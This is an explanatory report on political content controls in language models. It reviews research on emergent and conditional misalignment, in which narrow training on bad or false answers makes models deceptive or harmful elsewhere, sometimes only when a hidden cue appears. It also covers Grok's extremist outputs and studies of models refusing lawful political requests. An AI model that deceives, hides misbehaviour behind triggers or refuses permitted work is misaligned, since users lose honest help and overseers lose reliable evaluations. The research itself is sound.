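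The evidence for a real gap is strongest for Qwen3-Coder, because Booz Allen and Hirundo used different methods and found a gap in the same direction. For R1, the published evidence shows political refusals of ordinary coding work, but it does not settle whether political cues make the model's code less secure. None of the experiments isolates political training as the cause. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November 2026 that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour. That warning is better supported, because a standard coding test would not reveal the refusals or a gap between clients.

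Anyone with enough computing power could test the political explanation by giving R1 and two decensored versions of it, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1, the same coding tasks for clients in Tibet, in several other regions and in no named place. If political training makes R1's code for Tibet less secure, the security gap between Tibet and the other clients should be smaller in both decensored versions. Reliably detecting a difference of 4.4 points in any one model would take about 1,500 answers per client, six times as many as CrowdStrike collected for each prompt.

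## Does training a model to state falsehoods on one subject spread to others?

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has argued for years that political dishonesty makes AI dangerous. In April 2023, he announced plans for a ChatGPT rival called "TruthGPT" and worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct", Fortune (2023) reported. He went further in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that an AI made to say things it doesn't believe could "go insane and do terrible things".

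Musk's example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he tells it, HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep them from learning what it was, so it concluded that it had to take them there dead. In *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus agreed with Musk that safe AI depends on truthfulness but doubted that Musk meets that standard himself.

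Patel was less convinced, arguing that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so an AI could be rigorous about physics without being trustworthy in other ways. Patel added that a model can learn to deceive without political training, for example if its developer rewards it for claiming to have solved a problem.

Experiments since 2025 give Musk's claim some support, though none involved a model reasoning from conflicting orders as HAL did. In these experiments, models fine-tuned on bad answers to one kind of question sometimes began giving bad answers to very different ones. None of the experiments used political censorship, so the main difficulty is deciding how far their results apply to it.

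### Insecure code and praise for Nazis

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, the effect that CrowdStrike later suspected in R1. "Misaligned" here means behaving harmfully or deceptively in ways the developer did not want.

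In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is the better guide to how the model behaved in general. When the researchers changed the eight questions to resemble coding tasks, the rate rose to 65 percent.

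Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests and did not become broadly misaligned. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its training data the users requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. It didn't become broadly misaligned either, at least on the standard questions, so the code itself could not explain the effect. Giving a teacher the flawed code they asked for is helpful, but giving it to a user who doesn't know it is flawed suggests malice or indifference.

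Later results make this contrast less clear. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing material for a class. In Nadaf's tests, copies of a much smaller Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8 percent of the time after training on the teaching version.

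A political denial resembles the original insecure code in that a user asks a sincere question and gets a bad answer without warning. But it also resembles the teaching version if the training examples give an innocent reason for the answer, such as a legal duty.

### Why would a narrow lesson spread?

In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, including villains and people who give terrible advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens such characters, because writing like one of them helps the model reproduce the training examples. On this account, the model also picks up the character's other habits.

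Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice in the same areas did not. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

They then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature that grew stronger after the bad training was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

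Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts, but it didn't make the model state more falsehoods. Strengthening a different feature, associated with sarcasm, did increase falsehoods. Malice and inaccuracy can therefore spread separately, so political training might make a model less truthful in general without making it praise dictators.

In July 2026, Nadaf tested the persona explanation in another way, by having a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same text after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, which suggests that the model already had a general representation of a reckless speaker before any training on bad data.

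Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad data, after which 27.7 percent of its answers on other subjects were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the "reckless speaker" part of the activations throughout training, none were. Removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the "reckless speaker" part to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

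The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left nothing to spread. The result from adding the reckless part doesn't have this problem and is better evidence that a persona can cause broad misalignment, though Nadaf tested only one model.

### Does honesty suffer too?

Most of these tests count malicious or harmful answers, so a model that gave false answers without being malicious or harmful could pass them. The MASK benchmark measures honesty more directly. It records what a model states as true when it isn't under pressure to lie, then checks whether the model contradicts this when it is. A higher score means more honest answers.

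Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave the test to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B before and after fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. The score fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, the unmodified Llama scored 53.6 percent, so scores may vary by a few points without fine-tuning, but the ten-point drop is considerably larger.

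Herbster and colleagues also reversed the loss of honesty without retraining. They identified a pattern in the original Llama's activations that separated honest from dishonest answers, and used it to adjust the misaligned version as it generated answers. The misaligned version's MASK score rose to 79.4 percent, well above the original's. The bad training apparently left the internal difference between honest and dishonest answers largely intact, much as Qwen's political training seems to have left it able to recognise many of its own false answers.

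This experiment shows that narrow training can damage honesty on other subjects. But the persona explanation might apply only to data that suggests a reckless or malicious author. Risky financial advice, which can ruin people, may fit that description better than a false account of a 1989 protest, which contains no dangerous advice.

### Harmless falsehoods

In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained models on wrong answers that contained no harmful content. The answers covered school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The researchers had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. GPT-4.1 mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels.

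The table shows examples from a small Qwen model. The levels depend on how badly the reasoning goes wrong, so the final number at level 5 can be closer to the truth than the one at level 3.

| Level of wrongness | Mathematics problem (correct answer: 108) | Where to see the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
| 5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked all the copies the usual questions about unrelated subjects. The copy trained on the mildest mathematical errors gave misaligned answers 4 percent of the time, and the copy trained on the worst did so more than 60 percent of the time. The other three subjects showed the same trend. The researchers also found it in a smaller Qwen model and in Google's Gemma.

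The models lost little general capability. Some versions trained on trivia did slightly worse on general knowledge, and some trained on cooking followed instructions less well, but these losses did not grow as the training data became more wrong. A standard benchmark could therefore miss the change almost completely.

The 60 percent figure includes misaligned answers of all kinds, not just lies. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured dishonesty separately, as one of eight traits they tracked in the model's activations while it answered neutral questions. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) rose most, and they rose more when the training answers were more wrong.

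Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is "internal inconsistency", a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true. After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words, but when choosing among six options, it still assigned the true answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

The multiple-choice result doesn't prove that the model kept its old beliefs. The training examples were all ordinary questions and answers, so the model may not have learned to be wrong in the multiple-choice format. A probe of the model's activations gave more mixed results, with the trained falsehoods becoming harder to distinguish from the truth.

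Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously incorrect advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor. This also conflicts with the idea that wronger answers always do more harm. The result may be partly because their scoring excluded absurd or satirical answers, which models trained on the obviously incorrect advice gave more often. Both kinds of advice were also harmful, so the steep rise in *Knowingly Wrong* may be specific to harmless falsehoods.

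### One false fact at a time

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran a second experiment that is closer to political censorship, since developers would not train a commercial model on thousands of absurd sums. They changed one fact at a time, choosing 12 facts that Qwen already represented as true, including the result of the Brexit referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis.

For each fact, they built three sets of training answers:

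- **True.** The answers gave the real outcome.
- **Instructed-false.** The model that wrote the answers had instructions to assert a false outcome, such as a victory for Remain, and never to acknowledge that it was false.
- **Immersive-false.** The instructions described a world in which the false outcome had happened, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the training data contained only the questions and answers. With both false versions, the model learned to state the same falsehood.

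They then used a probe to measure how strongly the model still represented the original fact as true. The probe gave each statement a score, with higher scores for statements that the model seemed to represent as true. They defined the "surviving belief" *B* as

*B* = (*T* − *F*) / *s*,

where *T* is the average score of true statements about the fact, *F* is the average score of the false ones, and *s* is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated text. If *B* is large, the truth still outranks the falsehood inside the model. If *B* is below zero, the falsehood has taken over.

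Among the instructed-false models, those with more surviving belief tended to be more misaligned. Across the 12 facts, the correlation was 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and 0.77 on a second set, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The model trained on a falsehood about Pluto was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted.

The instructed-false version did more harm than the immersive one for 11 of the 12 facts. For the remaining fact, about mitochondria, it did more harm on one set of questions and the same amount on the other. Most of the immersive models had negative surviving belief. The researchers' explanation is that a model can adopt a coherent false world as true, so it can state the falsehood without contradicting itself. They say a bare denial leaves the old fact in place, so the model learns to assert something it still represents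 as false.

The difference was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the world's largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some other facts, including Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. School facts like the largest ocean appear very often in training data, which may make them harder to change than a recent news event, though the study did not test this.

Another possible explanation is that models trained on the instructed-false answers may have picked up some trace of the instruction to deceive through subliminal learning. The models learned from answers written by the same model, which was explicitly told to be incorrect when it wrote the instructed-false version. A simple program could tell the two false versions apart by their wording about 89 percent of the time, but it did little better than chance on facts it had not seen.

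Another experiment by Wang and colleagues partly answers this objection. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding incorrect answers, without giving it any text from a deceptive teacher, and it still became misaligned. The general effect therefore doesn't require hidden traces in the text, though such traces could still explain some of the difference between the two kinds of false training in *Knowingly Wrong*.

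### What this might mean for a censored event

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave censorship to future research, so applying their results to it is extrapolation. Suppose a model learned in pre-training that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and its developer then fine-tunes it to state that nobody died. That training would resemble the instructed-false condition. If it has the same effect, the model could become somewhat less honest about other subjects, such as medicine or its own work.

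A developer could instead remove mentions of the killings from the pre-training data and add many consistent official accounts, which resembles the immersive condition. The model would give the same false answer, but it would have little or no contrary knowledge to suppress, so its honesty on other subjects should suffer less.

The evidence that Qwen and R1 retain knowledge after training suggests that much of today's political training is closer to the first case. But many official accounts are much milder than a denial that anyone died. A reply that praises the government for restoring stability may leave out the deaths without contradicting them. Such an answer might not reach the lowest level on the scale in *Knowingly Wrong*.

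Political training also teaches a model many related claims that may form a coherent story. A model trained on official Chinese positions about Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang learns a consistent account in which the Chinese government is benevolent and its critics are misinformed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed only one fact at a time, so their results can't show whether dozens of linked falsehoods would worsen the conflict or help the model resolve it.

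Training a model on true statements can create the same conflict. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update that contradicts what a model has learned is indistinguishable, for the model, from a false one. If a model really did represent the official version of 1989 as true, decensoring it with accurate answers might carry a similar risk. Musk's argument is about making AI lie, but this mechanism would depend only on training a model against what it already represents as true.

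### Refusals and small doses

In real political training, Chinese models often learn to refuse instead of stating a falsehood, which should limit any spread of dishonesty. A refusal doesn't require the model to contradict what it represents as true, and refusing some requests is consistent with being a helpful assistant. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also distinguish withholding information from stating something the model represents as false. Recent models have moved from refusing to reframing, which could increase the risk because reframed answers may include claims that conflict with what the model represents as true.

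The share of bad examples also matters. In OpenAI's tests, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a set of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. In Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, about 3 percent was enough to install the control. A developer can therefore install a political control with a far smaller share of bad examples than caused visible misalignment in OpenAI's tests.

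Even a small share of bad training examples may affect a model. When only 5 percent of the examples were bad, GPT-4o passed the misalignment tests, but its toxic persona feature had already grown stronger.

The model and the length of training also matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected. Models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping early usually avoided both the misalignment and the loss of truthfulness. These results are hard to reconcile with the high rates that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found in a 27-billion-parameter model, so the effect evidently depends on the training data and settings as well as size.

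Twelve models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of model family, so they don't show that developers of the largest Chinese models face the greatest risk. A developer that checks its model's behaviour during fine-tuning could also stop before much damage occurs.

### Can later training repair the damage?

Political examples are only a small part of a commercial model's fine-tuning, and much of the rest teaches it to be helpful and accurate. OpenAI's results suggest that this other training could undo the damage. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it became misaligned, then trained it on secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent after 120 examples, and they describe the misalignment as fully suppressed after 200. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it has nothing to do with programming. On a wider set of tests, however, some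 bad behaviours did not quite return to their original levels.

Dubiński and colleagues found that good training can hide misalignment without removing all of it. They gave models the standard questions, then asked similar questions with a cue from the bad training data. For the insecure-code models in the first three rows of the table, the cue was an instruction to format the answer like Python code. For a model that had learned to put poison in fish recipes, the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea.

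| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% good answers | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good answers | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |

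With the right cue, the bad behaviour reappeared on subjects other than code and recipes, and the models could give harmful advice or deceive users. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they still found it when only 5 percent of the training data was insecure code.

The order of training seems to matter a lot. When a model was trained on bad answers and then on 10,000 good ones, it gave about one misaligned answer in 240, even with a cue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because Wang and colleagues used questions without cues. The cue had a much larger effect when the good and bad examples were mixed. The model could then learn to behave well in general and badly in one recognisable setting.

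If political training works like the mixed data, the cue would probably be Chinese politics. A model might answer questions about cooking or medicine honestly in ordinary conversations but less honestly when the prompt also mentioned Taiwan or a dissident group. The reports of worse code for politically sensitive clients fit this pattern, though they have other possible explanations. A general honesty test that didn't mention China would miss the problem.

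Testing a model in conversation may not be enough either. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training removed a model's misbehaviour in chat-style tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained matching models with and without political falsehoods and then compared their honesty on unrelated subjects. In one of the closest experiments, Naseh and colleagues showed that censored answers about Taiwan spread to other Chinese political subjects, but they didn't measure honesty elsewhere. CEIAS covered a wider range of subjects, with 5,760 questions about 37 countries and entities, and found official messaging in answers about other countries. This shows that political slant spreads, but not that the models state falsehoods about subjects outside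 politics.

The most relevant evidence from models with real political controls comes from Casademunt and colleagues, who trained Qwen to be honest on everyday subjects and tested whether this made it more honest about politics. That is the reverse of training on one subject and testing for effects on others. General training may affect a particular subject more easily than training on one subject affects a model's general behavior.

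A test of political falsehoods would need careful controls, because narrow training on an unrelated subject can also change a model's political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour coastal teams, using fewer than 100 examples for each. Both copies changed their political answers in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction, although Terry had expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. The original model had almost always given gay marriage a support rating of 9 out of 9, but both trained copies sometimes gave it 1.

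The sports training may have made Qwen less coherent. When asked to explain its rating on abortion, the coastal copy once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". So a change in a model's answers after political training would not by itself show that dishonesty had spread.

General honesty scores for existing Chinese models would not answer the question either. Llama-3.3-70B scored only about 54 to 56 percent on MASK before any bad training, and no law required Meta to give it Chinese political controls. A similar or lower score for a Chinese model could have the same causes as Llama's, rather than resulting from political controls.

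A better experiment would start with three copies of one pre-trained model. Researchers would train one to deny documented events in Chinese politics, another to refuse questions about those events, and the third to answer the questions accurately. They would give all three the same ordinary fine-tuning and test them on MASK with and without a mention of China. If training a model to deny political events makes it less honest elsewhere, the first copy should score lower than the other two. Comparing it with the copy trained to refuse would show whether learning to state falsehoods reduces honesty more than learning to refuse.

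Without such a test, the wide use of Chinese models gives only a rough upper limit on how much political training affects answers on other subjects. If it had made Qwen or DeepSeek give openly malicious answers to 20 percent of ordinary questions, as GPT-4o did on the eight selected questions, businesses and researchers would almost certainly have noticed. The extreme version of Musk's warning therefore doesn't describe today's controlled models. A ten-point loss on MASK, like the one in Llama, would be much harder to notice in everyday use.

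## Do political controls outside China carry the same costs?

Since July 2025, the White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) has set political conditions for the language models the US government buys. President Trump justified the order by arguing that ideological biases built into models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output", and he called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies.

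In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew Vikings and popes as people of various races, because Google had tuned it to show diversity and had not allowed for historical subjects. No government had asked for this tuning, which made Gemini's images less accurate. Google paused the image feature.

The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

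### From the order to the contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how federal agencies must apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees those agencies. Every new contract for a language model must include the two principles, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

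Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of how the model works, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Vought advised them not to demand the model's weights.

Some agencies went further than the executive order, which prohibits developers from intentionally adding a slant. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that bars models from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, even if the model picked up the slant by accident. Vendors must test for bias, check compliance every year and fix problems at their own expense, or the department can withhold payment.

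The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, first tightened its rules and then loosened them. Its March 2026 draft asked vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. Its June draft required them to "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The June draft no longer named DEI, but it banned partisan judgments introduced through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts, according to the law firm Venable (2026). It also let the government test models without warning, using benchmarks that would stay secret unless the government took action against the vendor.

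Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Many contractors resell a model that another company trained, so they can't easily guarantee its neutrality.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. It no longer bans partisan judgments and requires vendors only to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that the clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, and that formal rulemaking will follow.

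A day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon issued its own guidance. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that Pentagon offices can adapt the template contract language to each purchase. A company selling one model to several agencies could therefore face a different standard at each.

### How the American rules differ from China's

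| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| What the rules forbid | Subversion, separatism and harm to the nation's image, among much else | Manipulating answers to favour an ideology |
| How officials check | A security assessment, with banks of test questions and numerical pass marks | Mostly vendors' documents and bias tests, with no common pass mark; GSA can run its own tests |
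| What a company can lose | Permission to offer the service | Payment or the contract |

An American company can ignore the procurement rules and still offer its model to everyone except the government. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order as urging the government to be cautious about regulating how privately sold models work. But a company might not want to maintain separate versions for the government and the public, so the rules could affect both. The pressure may also be spreading beyond procurement. Ludwig's *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for "Woke AI"* (2026), an article critical of the administration, reported that the Federal Trade Commission was threatening companies over their models' politics.

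The two countries also restrict different things. Chinese law protects the state from certain statements, including some true ones. The American rules don't shield the government from criticism or list events that a model must deny, but they are vague. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that GSA's March draft had no standard for distinguishing "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. A vendor that can't tell what officials will object to may remove more than the rules require. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute critical of the order, predicted that it would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

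No published test appears to have compared a model before and after its developer adapted it to the American rules, so any claim about their effects is still a prediction. There is little reason to expect the rules to make models worse at mathematics or coding, since a vendor may be able to comply with paperwork and a revised system prompt. Because neutral answers are not always true, the rules are more likely to make models less accurate on political subjects.

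### When neutrality conflicts with truth

A model can stay neutral without becoming less accurate when people disagree about values. For example, it can set out the arguments for and against the death penalty without saying anything false. But if one side's position rests on a factual mistake, a truthful answer will put that side at a disadvantage.

Suppose two parties disagree about *N* factual questions, and one of them is right about a share *p*. A model that has to side with each party equally often, and has to answer every question, must give at least

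|*p* − 1/2| × *N*

wrong answers. If one party is right about 60 of 100 questions, the model must get at least ten wrong. It could avoid this by refusing 20 of the questions on which that party is right, but then the rule has produced refusals instead of errors. Or it could present both positions every time without choosing, which leaves readers to think the evidence is evenly divided when it isn't.

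The executive order doesn't require this kind of balance, since it calls for uncertainty only where the evidence is uncertain. The Department of Energy's clause comes closer to requiring it, because "viewpoint" can include a factual claim and the clause doesn't specify whether truth or neutrality takes priority when they conflict. The effect of these rules depends heavily on the test questions. A common method is to give a model matching prompts from opposite political sides and compare the answers. This works well for tax policy but badly for factual questions such as whether vaccines cause autism.

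Training for truth can also produce a political lean. In 2024, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during fine-tuning. They trained several to score true statements above false ones on subjects such as science and common sense, then used them to score matched pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. The lean was strongest on subjects such as climate and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

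This suggests that a developer could aim only for accuracy and still fail a neutrality test. It doesn't show that the left is correct more often, because many of the political statements were opinions that facts alone can't settle, and the models may have learned from their pre-training text to associate a factual style with left-leaning views.

A later Washington Post article, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), found a similar lean in commercial chatbots. It tested them with more than two dozen questions developed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all of its answers. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Even Grok, which its owner markets as an alternative to liberal chatbots, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average.

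Schaul measured which arguments the models presented, not whether those arguments were true, so Gemini's answers could be the most or least accurate of the three. A neutrality rule enforced with this test alone would push developers towards Gemini's approach without anyone checking how it affects accuracy.

### Grok in 2025

Grok is an example of a model whose owner tried to steer its politics. Musk had warned for years against making AI lie, but in 2025 his company xAI repeatedly had to explain the chatbot's political behaviour.

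In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction was a political content control because it kept one kind of criticism out of Grok's answers to protect the owner and a political ally.

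On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and monitor the bot around the clock.

The worst episode came on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had earlier added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July, xAI apologised and attributed the behaviour to an update outside the underlying model. It said that Grok had operated for about 16 hours under old instructions not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and had then echoed extremist posts.

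In November, Grok generated claims that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and would be better at resurrection than Jesus. Uren took this as a sign that imposing an ideology on a model produces unexpected results. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts.

The May episode is the clearest example of a side effect, because someone added an instruction about one political subject and it disrupted answers about baseball. A badly written political instruction in a system prompt can affect any answer. The July episode is harder to interpret because the instructions also concerned tone and engagement, and much of the content came from posts Grok was copying. It resembles emergent misalignment, but xAI's account doesn't involve any new training on bad answers. Nobody has identified a change that xAI made in the November case, so it is weak evidence about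 steering of any kind.

xAI also has an interest in blaming stray employees and old code instead of its own political aims. If its explanations are right, the damage in May and July came from instructions and ended when the company removed them. Nothing in these episodes suggests that Grok's weights became less capable.

The Grok incidents also can't show how often political steering goes wrong. People noticed these replies because they were outrageous, and nobody counted the ordinary ones Grok wrote during the same hours. Other companies may have changed their models' political instructions many times without anyone noticing. To estimate a rate, researchers would need random samples of replies from before, during and after many such changes. For the July incident, xAI could run a simpler test by giving the same model the same posts with each disputed instruction switched on and off.

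### Political refusals in American and Chinese models

American models refuse political requests too, sometimes more often than Chinese ones. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries, and half from questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, which the researchers adapted to other countries. They then asked a milder version of each prompt, in the form "Can you answer questions about [topic]?" They counted a refusal of the milder version as censorship, because that version contains little that could do harm.

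| Model | Refused the sensitive prompts | Refused the mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 refused far more of the sensitive prompts than Alibaba's Qwen, so a high refusal rate isn't proof of state control. However, Llama's 26.7 percent refusal rate is misleading because Yadav and colleagues left out the 87 percent of its replies to the mild prompts that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Complete refusals made up only 3.5 percent of all its replies.

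They also removed the part of Llama's internal activity that distinguished political prompts from prompts about other taboo subjects. Llama's refusal rate on the sensitive prompts fell from 63 to 15 percent, which suggests that the political subject itself triggered many of the refusals. But the method can do other damage, and it stopped LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens text for safety problems, from working at all. Some of the original tweets had also broken X's rules, so refusing to help with them could be ordinary caution.

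Setting the same request in different countries is a better way to separate political control from caution. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Menglin Liu and three colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

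| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 62 points when a request concerned China. General strictness can't explain the increase, because the requests were otherwise the same. The American models' rate rose by 23 points, but their refusals did not protect their own government. They never refused the version set in a democracy outside China, where the example cities included Washington and Atlanta. They may have been cautious because organising a petition in China can put the organiser at risk, but the study didn't test this.

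The Chinese models also refused requests to organise others more often than requests to express an opinion (60 percent versus 33 percent). Even for activities that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24 to 54 percent. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors tolerate some criticism but suppress posts that could bring people onto the streets.

The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests to write simple criticism, and an inability to recognise such criticism doesn't explain the refusals. Three of the four models agreed to classify the requests, and they correctly labelled 95 percent of the simple criticism as involving no mobilisation. The Chinese models also sometimes deflected instead of refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

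A comparison of harmful political requests with equally harmful requests on other subjects was inconclusive. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests, but randomly reassigning the models' countries produced a difference at least that large 24 percent of the time. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out. The evidence that Chinese models treat China differently is much stronger than the evidence that they refuse political requests in general more than American models do. The study also can't show that Chinese law caused the difference in how they treat China.

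Neither study tested a model built under Russian law. Yadav and colleagues included prompts about Russia, which the models refused relatively often, but those refusals don't show how Russia's restrictions affect Russian models.

### Is ordinary safety training a political control?

Some critics see little difference between political controls and the safety training that nearly every developer uses. In both cases, a company decides what a model should refuse, trains it to do so and rarely explains each decision. Ideas about what counts as hateful or dangerous are also partly political. Llama 3.1's refusals show that an American model can refuse political questions on a large scale without a law requiring it. China's standard puts socialist values, discrimination and privacy in one list of risks, so a Chinese developer may treat them all as one safety problem.

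The usual reply is that refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent protects people from injury, while refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square protects a government from embarrassment. This difference matters, but a refusal's purpose is hard to observe, and companies can misdescribe it. One way to test the stated purpose is to change the country in the request. If a refusal is meant to prevent public disorder, the model should be about as cautious when the request concerns Shanghai as when it concerns Atlanta.

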